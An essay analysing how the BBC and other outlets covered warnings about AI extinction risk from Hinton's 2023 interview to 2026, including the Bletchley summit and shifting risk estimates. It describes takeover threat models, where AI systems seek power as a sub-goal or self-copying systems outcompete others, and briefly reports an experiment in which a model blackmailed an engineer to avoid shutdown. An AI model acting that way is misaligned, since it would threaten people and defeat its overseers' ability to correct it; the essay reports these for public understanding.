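# The BBC and warnings about AI risk, from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 interview to 2026

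## Geoffrey Hinton's BBC interview of May 2023

Since May 2023 the BBC, Britain's publicly funded broadcaster, has carried warnings that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or cause human extinction. Several came from scientists who had helped build the technology. The first came from Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, who spoke to the BBC on the day the public learned that he was leaving Google.

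In Britain, 80% of adults use the BBC's services each week, according to figures from the regulator Ofcom in RadioToday's *Ofcom warns BBC over trust and major savings* (2026), and 77% use it for news each month, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom says BBC still meeting public service commitments*. The BBC's weekly audience abroad passed half a billion for the first time in 2026 and now stands at 502 million, with BBC News alone reaching 467 million. These are the BBC's own figures, published in *BBC achieves record-breaking global audience of more than half a billion* (2026) by AIB, a broadcasters' trade association.

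Unlike British newspapers, the BBC also has a duty of "due impartiality" under its agreement with the government. The UK government's *Updates to BBC Framework Agreement* (2022) was the most recent statement of that duty before the Hinton interview. Due impartiality means treating a subject fairly and giving each view the weight that the subject and the evidence call for, which does not require equal time. The duty is harder to apply where qualified people disagree, as they did in 2023 about whether AI could ever seize control. Ofcom's *BBC Online Material* (2017) explains that the regulator could give an opinion on the BBC's web articles but had "no enforcement powers" over them. Enforceable rules for the website came only on 19 November 2026, with Ofcom's *BBC Online Material Code* (2026). In the same month RadioToday reported that 54% of the BBC's news audience rate it highly for impartiality,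 compared with 65% for accuracy.

Hinton was 75 when he gave the interview. He had worked on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills from data, since 1972, when few researchers expected the idea to succeed. In the 1980s he and his colleagues proposed backpropagation, a method of training these networks by tracing each error back through the system and correcting the numbers that caused it. He left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada that decade because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto built a network that learned to identify objects in photographs, and Google bought their company for $44 million. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024.

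### How the story broke

Cade Metz of the New York Times first reported Hinton's resignation from Google, on Monday 1 May 2023. He had interviewed Hinton at home in Toronto in the last week of April, after Hinton gave notice. By early afternoon in New York, Prakash's *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023) had summarised the story for the business magazine Fortune. Hinton was by then in London. In *The godfather of AI* (2023), an interview for the weekly Spectator, Ben Lazarus describes meeting Hinton at his house in north London ten minutes after the New York Times announcement.

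The BBC's page for the filmed interview gives the day as Monday, but a second Fortune article, Taylor (2023), *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, gives it as Tuesday. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reprinted an early version of the BBC's text as *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023), which includes the words "BBC interview on Monday". RNZ posted it at 2:07 pm local time on 2 May, when it was 3:07 am in London and still Monday evening in New York. The interview therefore took place on 1 May, and Taylor probably took the date from the day the BBC's article circulated.

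The same day, Hinton denied on Twitter that he had left Google in order to criticise it. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, as DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported. Two and a half years later, he told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his exit so that he could speak freely.

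### Shared weights

Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4, the model that the American company OpenAI had released that March, already had far more general knowledge than any person, though it reasoned less well. As far as he could judge, chatbots were "not more intelligent than us" yet, but he thought they soon might be. He had changed his mind recently. He told Metz that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. To Lazarus he now suggested "maybe 20 years, maybe five years", and said he had been shaken partly by PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny.

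Hinton argued that machines might overtake people because copies of a neural network can share what they learn. A network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the others, and it learns by changing them. Engineers can copy these numbers exactly and run the same network on many machines at once. During training, each copy processes a different portion of the data and calculates how its weights should change. The machines then combine these changes and apply the result to every copy, so each one gains what all of them learned.

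Speaking to the BBC, Hinton compared this to a group of 10,000 people in which, whenever one person learned something, "everybody automatically knew it". If each of them spent a day studying a different subject, they would all know 10,000 new subjects by that night. One student learning a subject a day would need more than 27 years to cover as many. People cannot share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. They have to teach each other by talking, which Hinton called "a slow and painful business" in his conversation with Lazarus. He also told Lazarus that a patient with a rare condition is lucky to find a doctor who has seen one other case, while a digital doctor might have seen 100 million patients, including dozens with that condition.

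Hinton's argument is sound within its limits, and it explains well why a chatbot knows about so many subjects. He told the BBC that copies share what they learn "instantly", which describes training better than use. The ChatGPT of 2023 did not change its weights while it talked to people, so a copy that helped one user with a tax form passed nothing to the copy helping the next. Hinton also needed a different argument to address what a system would do with its knowledge.

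### Sub-goals and power

A sub-goal is a goal that a system adopts because it helps to reach the goal it was given. In his interview with Zhao, Hinton gave the example of a trip to America, where the first thing to do is get to an airport. A system that can set sub-goals is more useful because nobody has to spell out every step. But some sub-goals, such as gaining money, access to computers or influence over people, would help with almost any task. A capable system might therefore work out that it should pursue them, even if nobody had asked it to and its original goal was harmless.

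The BBC presented this argument to its readers in a narrow form, in which the danger starts with a person who means harm. The reporter asked Hinton to elaborate on a remark in the New York Times about "bad actors", and he described what he called "kind of a nightmare scenario". Someone like Vladimir Putin might decide to give robots the ability to create their own sub-goals, which might eventually include "I need to get more power".

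On the same day, Hinton gave Lazarus a version of the warning that did not require a bad actor. He said people would "inevitably" let AI systems create sub-goals because that makes the systems efficient, and that power would be among the first sub-goals the systems derived. He compared them to a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon so that his mother will pick it up. The baby is learning to control her, which helps him get everything else he wants. If the danger lies with dictators, the policy remedy is to keep the technology away from them, but the version in the Spectator applies equally to a well-meaning company with a product to sell.

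Both forms of the argument have the same gap, because a system will not necessarily seek power just because power would help it. A traveller to America, for example, needs an airport but seldom tries to buy the airline. Whether a system seeks power depends largely on how freely it can act, what else its training has instilled, and whether seizing control is easier than doing the job. Hinton gave a partial answer, again in the Spectator. He argued that if there were several very capable systems and any of them began to copy itself, the best at copying would crowd out the rest, and kindness to humans might be no advantage in that contest. This argument from natural selection holds only if systems do start to copy themselves, which he presented as a possibility.

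Metz noted that many experts, including many of Hinton's own students and colleagues, called the threat hypothetical. Some evidence has appeared since. In 2025, Hinton told Zhao about an experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail after reading emails suggesting that an engineer was having an affair and might switch it off. This supports the idea that a system can arrive at self-preservation as a sub-goal, but the researchers had designed the situation to elicit such behaviour, so the result cannot show how often it would arise in ordinary use.

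### Below the headline

The BBC headlined its article *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, but the text included a good deal that tempered both the warning and the resignation. Hinton expected AI to bring many more benefits than risks "in the shorter term", "so I don't think we should stop developing this stuff." He argued that if everyone in the United States stopped, China would simply gain a big lead. He called Google "very responsible" and said his praise would be more credible now that he no longer worked there. The article gave his age as a factor in his leaving in the fifth paragraph, but didn't report his remarks about benefits and China until the second half.

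Hinton spoke to Lazarus of "wonderful" short-term gains in medicine and elsewhere. Sara Brown, an editor at MIT's business school, reported that he also said such benefits are one reason development is hard to stop.

The BBC article mentioned the pause letter alongside his views. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity" and asking AI laboratories to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported that about 1,400 technology leaders, including Elon Musk, signed around that time. Bengio signed too. The signatories also wanted developers to work with policymakers to create rules for AI much faster. The BBC described the letter as a call to pause everything more advanced than the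 then-current version of ChatGPT, and did not mention the six-month minimum.

It also left out that Hinton had not signed. He explained why elsewhere. He told Metz that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly before he resigned. Smithsonian Magazine reported that he also told CNN the United States should not stop while countries such as China carried on.

Hinton's statements to the BBC and the New York Times seemed to conflict on whether AI development should slow down. "I don't think they should scale this up more," he told Metz of the New York Times, until the companies understood whether they could control it. He probably thought restraint would be wise but did not believe it would happen. "I don't think there's any chance whatsoever of getting a pause," he told Lazarus. Neither the BBC nor the New York Times asked him about the apparent contradiction in print.

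### The article as journalism

The headline and the first sentence both use the word "godfather", which gave readers who had never heard of Hinton a reason to listen. The BBC also called Bengio "another so-called godfather of AI". Bengio had signed the pause letter, so the article now had two godfathers who were worried. The same sentence mentioned LeCun only as the third winner of the Turing Award. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was sceptical. "I completely disagree with the idea that machines will dominate humans," he told MIT Technology Review that week, in a remark that Smithsonian Magazine picked up. The BBC did not ask him for his view or quote him.

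The BBC quoted one outside commentator, Matt Clifford, chairman of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body that funds ambitious science. Speaking in a personal capacity, he supported Hinton in moderate terms, saying that the announcement "underlines the rate at which AI capabilities are accelerating". He saw an enormous upside and wanted urgent investment in safety. In Google's statement, its chief scientist Jeff Dean promised a "responsible approach" but did not address Hinton's argument. The BBC also wrote that Hinton "joins a growing number of experts" with concerns, but did not indicate that other experts thought the concerns misplaced.

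It is debatable whether that fell short of due impartiality. This was a first-day story about one man's resignation, and a broadcaster can balance its coverage of a subject over several reports. Hinton himself also supplied the strongest qualifications in the piece. Still, one sentence of dissent would have been enough, and Metz found room for one.

The BBC also reported Hinton's regret more starkly than its source did. Its second paragraph described him as "saying he now regretted his work" in a statement to the New York Times. Metz had written, after a long interview, that a part of Hinton regretted it. When Lazarus asked him directly that Monday, Hinton answered, "I don't really have regrets". He explained more fully to Zhao in 2025 that he feels no guilt, since he would make the same choices again with the same knowledge, but is sorry that AI is arriving faster than people can learn to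 live with it.

On the central danger, though, the BBC's text was milder than it might have been, and did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". Hinton told Lazarus there was now "a significant chance" that AI would wipe out humanity and, when pressed for a figure, said 50 per cent. He reasoned, in what he admitted was a very sloppy summary of the philosopher Blaise Pascal, that with two possible outcomes and very little understanding, one should say the odds are even. The figure was more an admission of ignorance than a forecast. Extinction reached the headlines at the end of the month, with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement.

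The weakest part of the BBC article is the explainer at the end. It begins sensibly, with AI that recommends videos and filters job applications. It then turns to "the rise of AGI - artificial general intelligence", which it describes as AI that can be trained to do several things "within a remit", such as ChatGPT. Most people in the field use the term for something much more capable. Lazarus defined it as AI "at least as competent as a human thinker" and called it the next landmark. A reader who trusted the BBC's definition would conclude that what Hinton feared was already available, although he had said earlier in the article that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people.

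The BBC's journalist ends with a comment of their own, which begins "Make no mistake" and warns that "we are on a speeding train right now" and that it may one day start building its own tracks. The tracks are a fair picture of a system that sets its own sub-goals. The train is more slanted because it has no driver or brake, whereas Hinton had told the BBC that governments had to make sure AI developers thought hard about "how to stop it going rogue".

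### How "quite scary" travelled

News outlets in several countries repeated Hinton's phrase "quite scary" but changed what it referred to. In the BBC's early text, which RNZ reprinted, Hinton says that he can now speak freely about what the dangers of AI in general might be, "and some of them are quite scary". The BBC's later version narrowed this to the dangers "of AI chatbots". Two wire reporters, O’Brien and Grantham-Philips, repeated the chatbot version, and their text also ran in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*. In Fortune, Taylor applied the phrase to the threats from "chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT". IBTimes UK's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google* reported that Hinton found ChatGPT itself quite scary. The Irish newspaper Business Post used the phrase in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns of immediate danger*, although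 Hinton had told the BBC that the near term would bring more good than harm.

Coverage of the rest of the interview shifted in the same direction. Taylor opened with a nightmare in which chatbots like ChatGPT begin to seek power, and mentioned Putin, on whom Hinton's scenario had depended, only further down. DW credited Hinton with the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", which comes from the pause letter he had not signed. The Independent titled a 48-second clip *AI ‘godfather’ warns of ‘existential risk’ of robotic intelligence after quitting Google*. The BBC's written article never used the term "existential risk", though it may have come from the filmed interview. Hinton's hopeful remarks fared worse. IBTimes UK was one of the outlets that reported his view of the benefits at all, and it described "many more benefits than risks" as something he believed "to some small degree".

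## The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, May to November 2023

On 30 May 2023, four weeks after Hinton's interview, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were building the most capable AI systems. No leaders from Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

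The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) includes their preamble, which was more than twice as long. In it they wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might open up discussion. The signatories gave no probability of extinction and did not describe how AI might cause it, so people who disagreed about both could sign, but reporters had to find the explanation elsewhere.

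### The BBC's report of 30 May

The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* repeated the headline's warning in its first sentence, which also mentioned the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The third paragraph gave the text of the statement, and the fourth read in full, "But others say the fears are overblown." The BBC's earlier report on Hinton's resignation had not quoted anyone who held that view.

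The BBC illustrated the danger with four scenarios from the Center for AI Safety's website. People could weaponise AI, for example by using drug-discovery tools to build chemical weapons. AI-generated misinformation could destabilise society and make collective decisions harder. Fewer and fewer people could control AI, allowing regimes to impose narrow values through surveillance and censorship. Or people could become dependent on machines, as in the film Wall-E.

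None of these is the scenario Hinton had described to the BBC, in which a system seeks power for itself. Only the first involves killing people on a large scale, and the BBC did not explain how even that would lead to extinction. Permanent censorship or helplessness might count as an existential risk in the wider sense that includes a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's prospects, but the article did not draw that distinction. Readers who wanted to know how AI could wipe out humanity had to play the embedded clip of Hinton's interview. Leaving his full argument out of the text probably made the doubters look stronger.

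The BBC quoted three of them by name. LeCun had written on Twitter that AI researchers most commonly reacted to "these prophecies of doom" by "face palming". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, had earlier told the BBC that current AI was "nowhere near capable enough for these risks to materialise", and that talk of them had distracted attention from near-term harms. The BBC gave the most space to Elizabeth Renieris, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. She expected AI to multiply biased automated decisions that nobody could contest, and to spread misinformation, "thereby fracturing reality". She also argued that many AI tools "free ride" on human writing, art and music, and that their creators had moved wealth and power from the public to a few private companies.

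LeCun made a claim about what most researchers think, which his tweet could not establish. A list of signatures could not establish it either, since people choose whether to sign. Narayanan's remark about the AI of the time is compatible with the statement, because the signatories were worried about systems that nobody had built yet. His complaint about distraction is harder to reconcile with it. Renieris said she worried more about risks closer to the present, but she did not say that extinction was impossible.

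Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied in the same article that present and future risks "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically", because work on today's problems could help with later ones. This is reasonable for research, since a method for finding out why a system turned down a loan application might also help to detect one that was deceiving its operators. It is less convincing for public attention, because headlines and summit agendas have limited room, as critics of the Bletchley summit complained in the autumn.

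That same week, Radio 4, the BBC's main speech station, took up the doubts in *AI and human extinction*, an episode of its science programme Inside Science. The producers asked whether the concerns were justified or "overblown scaremongering", and whether listeners should prepare for "a Terminator-style takeover". The guests were Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Stephen Cave, director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The 28-minute programme also covered wildflower meadows and the DNA of a sled dog from the 1920s.

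### The BCS letter

In July the BBC reported on an open letter organised by a British professional body, BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, to counter "AI doom". BCS had begun collecting signatures on 7 June, and more than 1,370 people had signed by the time the letter was published. They included Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of technology at Oxford, and Anne-Marie Imafidon, who runs the educational organisation Stemettes. The letter began by saying that AI was not an existential threat and predicted that it would do great good if people made the right choices about how to develop and use it.

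The first sentence of the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* quotes the letter as calling AI a "force for good, not a threat to humanity", which drops the condition and the word "existential". The signatories had not claimed that AI posed no threat. Several told the BBC that they wanted regulation, and Hema Purohit, who leads on digital health for BCS, gave the need for rules on testing and governance as a reason for signing.

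The BBC also remarked that none of the signatories "are as well known as Elon Musk, or run major AI companies like OpenAI". This was accurate and told readers something useful about who was on each side, but fame is a poor measure of expertise, and people who run AI companies have a commercial interest in how powerful their products seem. The comparison with Musk was also an odd choice. The article mentioned the pause letter, which Musk had signed, but left out the extinction statement of about six weeks earlier. Comparing the BCS signatories with Hinton and Bengio would have told readers more about the scientific disagreement.

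Richard Carter, the founder of a cybersecurity company that uses AI, made the main objection to the warnings. He called the existential threat "too far-fetched" and said "We're just not in any kind of a position where that's even feasible". Like Narayanan, he was talking about the present. He compared ChatGPT to a knowledgeable but excitable 12-year-old, and argued that companies would always need people to take responsibility when something went wrong. That is a good reason for companies to keep people involved, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

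Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, said the letter showed that the British technology community did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". A letter that people choose to sign cannot show what a whole community believes, however many sign it. The BBC did not point this out or quote a signatory of the extinction statement in reply. The article was about whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but the caveat the BBC added was about a prediction that AI could automate the equivalent of up to 300 million jobs.

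### Bletchley Park

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The BBC's preview, *Can Rishi Sunak's big summit save us from AI nightmare?*, opened with the question of whether AI would "save humanity or destroy us".

Much of the article covered more ordinary problems. The reporter cited a study in which researchers estimated that within four years the AI sector could use as much energy as a country the size of the Netherlands, and added that delegates would not discuss this. The reporter also described a friend's marketing firm, which had gone from five copywriters to one, who now checked text written by ChatGPT. Another passage covered bias in tools already on sale. Gina Neff, who ran an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, objected to the summit's priorities. She said people were concerned about their jobs, their news and their ability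 to communicate, and about threats to "people, communities, and frankly, the planet".

The preview gave readers a clear picture of a lost job but no such detail about the extreme risks. The reporter listed "advanced AI choosing to control itself" among threats from a government report but did not explain why a system might do that. Bengio had explained why a few days earlier, on a panel at Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs. He said that nobody knew how to build an AI system that "will behave as intended", and that companies were racing to build stronger ones anyway. The BBC quoted only his policy comments from that event. He wanted governments to register and license the most powerful models, and to start with small steps.

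Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, sat on the same panel. She said discussions of AI became "quite dystopian and sci-fi quite quickly", and that "powerful, generally men" would warn of killer robots when many other harms were more immediate and mundane. Her example was a 14-year-old boy whose school thought ChatGPT had written his essay, and who had no way to prove otherwise. She accepted that existential threat was "part of the story". If her colleagues shared her view, that would explain why the preview had so much about everyday problems under a frightening headline.

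On the summit's opening day, the BBC led with Kleinman's interview with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The report, *Rishi Sunak*, carried in its headline his remark that AI firms could not "mark their own homework", a phrase he had also used in a speech six days before. Sunak wanted governments or other outsiders to test AI systems, and told Kleinman that many companies had already given Britain access to their models before release. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the government had asked for the models' weights, but the companies refused, and officials settled for testing through a chat interface.

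The BBC gave doubters less space in this report than in May. It noted that Musk had warned of extinction the day before he arrived, and added that "many experts consider warnings like this overblown", but it did not name any or give their reasons. The only outside academic it quoted, Caitlin Bentley of King's College London, called the summit's declaration an "important milestone" and asked for more investment in AI education.

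Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, challenged the summit's focus more seriously in a speech at the US embassy in London. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence and called for global action on them. But she argued that other harms "also feel existential" to the people who suffer them, such as a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or a young father imprisoned because facial recognition misidentified him. Harris (2023) therefore wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

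Harris used "existential" much more loosely than the signatories of the extinction statement. A wrongful imprisonment can ruin a life without threatening the species, and the two dangers call for different remedies. But her broader point does not depend on how she used the word, because a government can work on both dangers. The BBC's report listed her examples of present harms but quoted her as wanting to address "the full spectrum of AI risks to humanity", which obscured her contrast between humanity and individuals. It also left out that she took the extreme threats seriously.

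Sunak closed the week by interviewing Musk at Lancaster House in London on the evening of 2 November. He had defended the plan to Kleinman, saying Musk could bring "something valuable to the conversation". The Irish News (2023) reported that no broadcaster could show the event live and that nobody filmed it independently. Musk told Sunak that AI would eventually "be able to do everything" and that people would work only for personal satisfaction. The idea made Sunak uncomfortable, and he said that work gives people purpose. In *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, Henshall (2023) reported that Musk called himself "somewhat of a Cassandra", after the prophetess nobody believed. Musk also warned of humanoid robots that could chase people anywhere and might one day receive an unfriendly software update. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank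 CSIS, judged that the conversation and the summit had moved long-term risks to the front of the debate.

### What the declaration committed its signatories to

On the first day of the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They resolved to identify the risks of frontier AI together, build a shared scientific understanding of them, and each develop their own policies according to the risks. They also agreed to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. The declaration set no limits on what companies could build, included no penalties, and did not adopt the licensing that Bengio had wanted. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, called the summit's progress "limited, but meaningful",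 which seems right because rival powers reached an agreement, though it was not binding.

The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but did not mention extinction. They described problems in controlling AI and keeping it in line with human intentions. They also called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important".

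The BBC's summary of the declaration was milder than the original. Its 1 November report gave privacy breaches and job displacement as examples of the risks and left out catastrophic harm, even though the declaration mentions employment only as one of many areas where companies already use AI. The BBC also described frontier AI as systems that could exceed the most advanced of the day, and its preview had said that they "don't currently exist". The signatories' definition also included models that match the best existing ones. Under the BBC's definition, the summit was about hypothetical machines, so the complaint that it neglected the present seemed more persuasive than it should have.

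### Whether the coverage moved policy

On 30 May, Sunak responded to the warnings by telling reporters that people would be "concerned by the reports that AI poses existential risks" and that he wanted them to be reassured that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The BBC printed his answer near the end of its article. Eight days later, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the warning that dozens of experts had issued the week before.

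On 26 October, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk "right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. He also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. He said leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the largest AI developers were giving these warnings themselves.

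The government had been considering AI risk before the headlines of 30 May. On 24 May, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street and discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak asked the three why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and invited them to a summit he was already planning. The Center for AI Safety did not publish the statement until six days later. Either Sunak knew of it in advance or TIME's sources confused two conversations. If the sources were right about the invitation, he had decided on a summit before the BBC reported the statement, so that report did not prompt his decision.

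*The silent coup*, Dunn's (2026) investigation for the New Statesman, describes how warnings also reached the government privately. Henry de Zoete, an adviser who joined Downing Street in 2022, learned that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had told the White House they did not fully understand their own models. He arranged the same briefing for British officials. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of the prime minister's voice. Hassabis briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat. Matt Clifford, the only outside commentator in the BBC's article on Hinton's resignation, also advised Sunak.

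Hinton briefed a minister, Alex Burghart, shortly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to someone who was there, he pointed out that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do. Dunn relied largely on anonymous sources, so any single anecdote may be unreliable, but together they describe several direct contacts between the government and the people giving the warnings.

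Other observers explained the summit without mentioning the press. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the institute and the summit to the concern that followed ChatGPT's release. Kleinman said at Chatham House that the summit was "very much being driven by the Prime Minister", whom she described as "obsessed with AI".

None of this rules out a smaller effect. Sunak felt he had to reassure the public on 30 May because press coverage might have worried them. The BBC reaches more people in Britain than most outlets, so it may well have added to that pressure and made a summit on extreme risks easier to justify. But many newsrooms ran the same story on the same day, and Sunak spoke of "reports" in general. Showing that the BBC made the difference would require evidence such as a memo or a minister's recollection that tied a decision to its coverage.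 The government also influenced the BBC's coverage, since its summit gave the BBC a preview, an interview in Downing Street and several days of news.

The government's interest in extreme risks faded even though the warnings continued. In November 2024 Hassabis addressed the cabinet of Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, and, according to Dunn, presented AI as a solution to the government's problems. Three months later the government shifted its institute's focus from "safety" to "security", as Meyer reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025).

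## Hinton's later BBC interviews and the warnings of 2024 to 2026

The BBC continued to interview Hinton after the summit. In May 2024 he told Newsnight, its late-evening current affairs programme, that he was "very worried about AI taking lots of mundane jobs", TechSpot reported. He expected AI to create wealth, but HRreview's *AI ‘Godfather’ “very worried” about AI taking mundane jobs* reported that he feared most of it would go to people who were already rich. He therefore favoured a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every adult whether or not they work. He said he "was consulted by people in Downing Street" and had told them it was a good idea. Tech Newsday's *Geoffrey Hinton, “Godfather of AI” warns of economic and social impact* (2024) covered the interview on 20 May, so it probably aired that day or shortly before.

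Critics had complained that the extinction statement drew attention away from present harms, but in this BBC interview Hinton, one of its best-known signatories, argued for a basic income. His remedy is incomplete, because if the profits from AI go mainly to the technology's owners, a government would probably have to tax them to pay for it, and that tax may be harder to get through Parliament than the basic income itself.

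### "Not really, 10% to 20%"

Today, Radio 4's morning news programme, has guest editors for several editions each Christmas. One of them in 2024 was Sajid Javid, a former Conservative chancellor, whose key theme was AI, according to the notes for BBC Radio 4's *Bonus*, a podcast interview with him. The BBC's *Olympian Laura Kenny to guest edit Radio 4's Today* dates his programme to 27 December, which was a Friday. *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations to Stop Technology From Wiping Out Humanity*, an article from the American site Common Dreams, also gives the day as Friday. Hinton's interview therefore went out on 27 December 2024.

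The interviewer asked whether Hinton had changed his estimate of a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he replied. When Javid remarked that he was going up, Hinton said, "If anything."

The Guardian reported in its headline that Hinton had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity, meaning he now thought it more likely. Macao News reported in *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely* (2024) that he had "upped his previous prediction". Almost two years later, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) still reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) that Hinton had first given a figure of about 10% in 2023 and raised it a year later.

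The reports of a rise had some basis, since the top of Hinton's range was twice the old figure and his "If anything" leaned towards Javid's reading. But Javid introduced the idea of a rise, and Hinton's direct answer was that his view had not really changed. A roughly unchanged view would not have been much of a story. Reporters also chose which earlier figure to use for comparison. Hinton had given Lazarus a figure of 50 per cent in May 2023, and reporters who compared the Today interview with that one could have written that he had lowered his estimate.

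Hinton's estimate shifts easily because he never calculated it. In another interview, which Fortune reported, he said the probability of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%. He called his own estimate of 10% to 20% a "wild guess".

A weather forecaster who often gives a 10% chance of rain can check later whether it rained on about one in ten of those days. Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way, because extinction happens once or never. Humanity's survival to 2054 would not prove Hinton wrong, since he gave that outcome at least an 80% chance. His estimate expresses his belief that the danger is far too large to ignore but that survival is still more likely than not. It is not evidence that the danger grew between two interviews, and the gap between 10% and 15% is much smaller than his own uncertainty.

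Reporters have also applied the number to different events. Common Dreams wrote of extinction within three decades, while Hinton's remark in Fortune was about AI taking control, which people might survive. The South Korean outlet NewsTomato, in *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임”* (2026), gave his estimate as about 10% for the collapse of society and, a few paragraphs later, 10% to 20% for extinction.

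### "Very sad"

Hinton returned to BBC Radio 4 in January 2025 in *25 Years of the 21st Century*, a series that ended with an episode on AI. The programme notes mention his work on neural networks, his warning that machines could outsmart people, and his fear of autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

The following Christmas, two of Today's guest editors had strong views on AI. Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, planned an edition for 29 December 2025 on whether people could cope with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The actor Cate Blanchett told the BBC that she did not really know what robots and driverless cars were bringing anyone. She questioned whether the technology was useful, whereas LeCun and Narayanan had doubted in 2023 that it was dangerous.

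On 20 January 2026 Hinton gave Newsnight's Paddy O'Connell a 12-minute interview. It covered the arrival of superintelligence, who would gain and lose from AI, and China, according to Stellar Moments' summary of the broadcast, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). In his most widely quoted remark, Hinton said he was "very sad" that he had spent his life developing something "extremely dangerous" and that people "aren't taking the dangers seriously enough", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention*.

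This is consistent with what he had told Zhao months earlier, though it is easy to mistake for the regret that the BBC had attributed to him in 2023. Part of his complaint was also about other people's response to the danger, not his own research.

### The warnings of September 2026

Another resignation brought extinction back into the headlines that autumn, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He said AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's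 extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). American television news also reported his figure, as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

Axios noted that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon denied that the fears were a sales pitch and wrote that executives and senior researchers sounded measured in the press but expressed fear in private. Outsiders cannot check private remarks, but telling investors that a company has no plan for controlling its main product would be unlikely to help sell its shares.

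Newsnight interviewed Hinton on Wednesday 9 September. Phoenix's (凤凰网) *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) drew on a Business Insider report of the interview. Hinton said that 10% was a not unreasonable estimate, but that nobody knew how to make a good one and it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, was astonished, although Hinton had given Radio 4 listeners a range of up to 20% about twenty months earlier. Within two days, Phoenix had also misattributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon.

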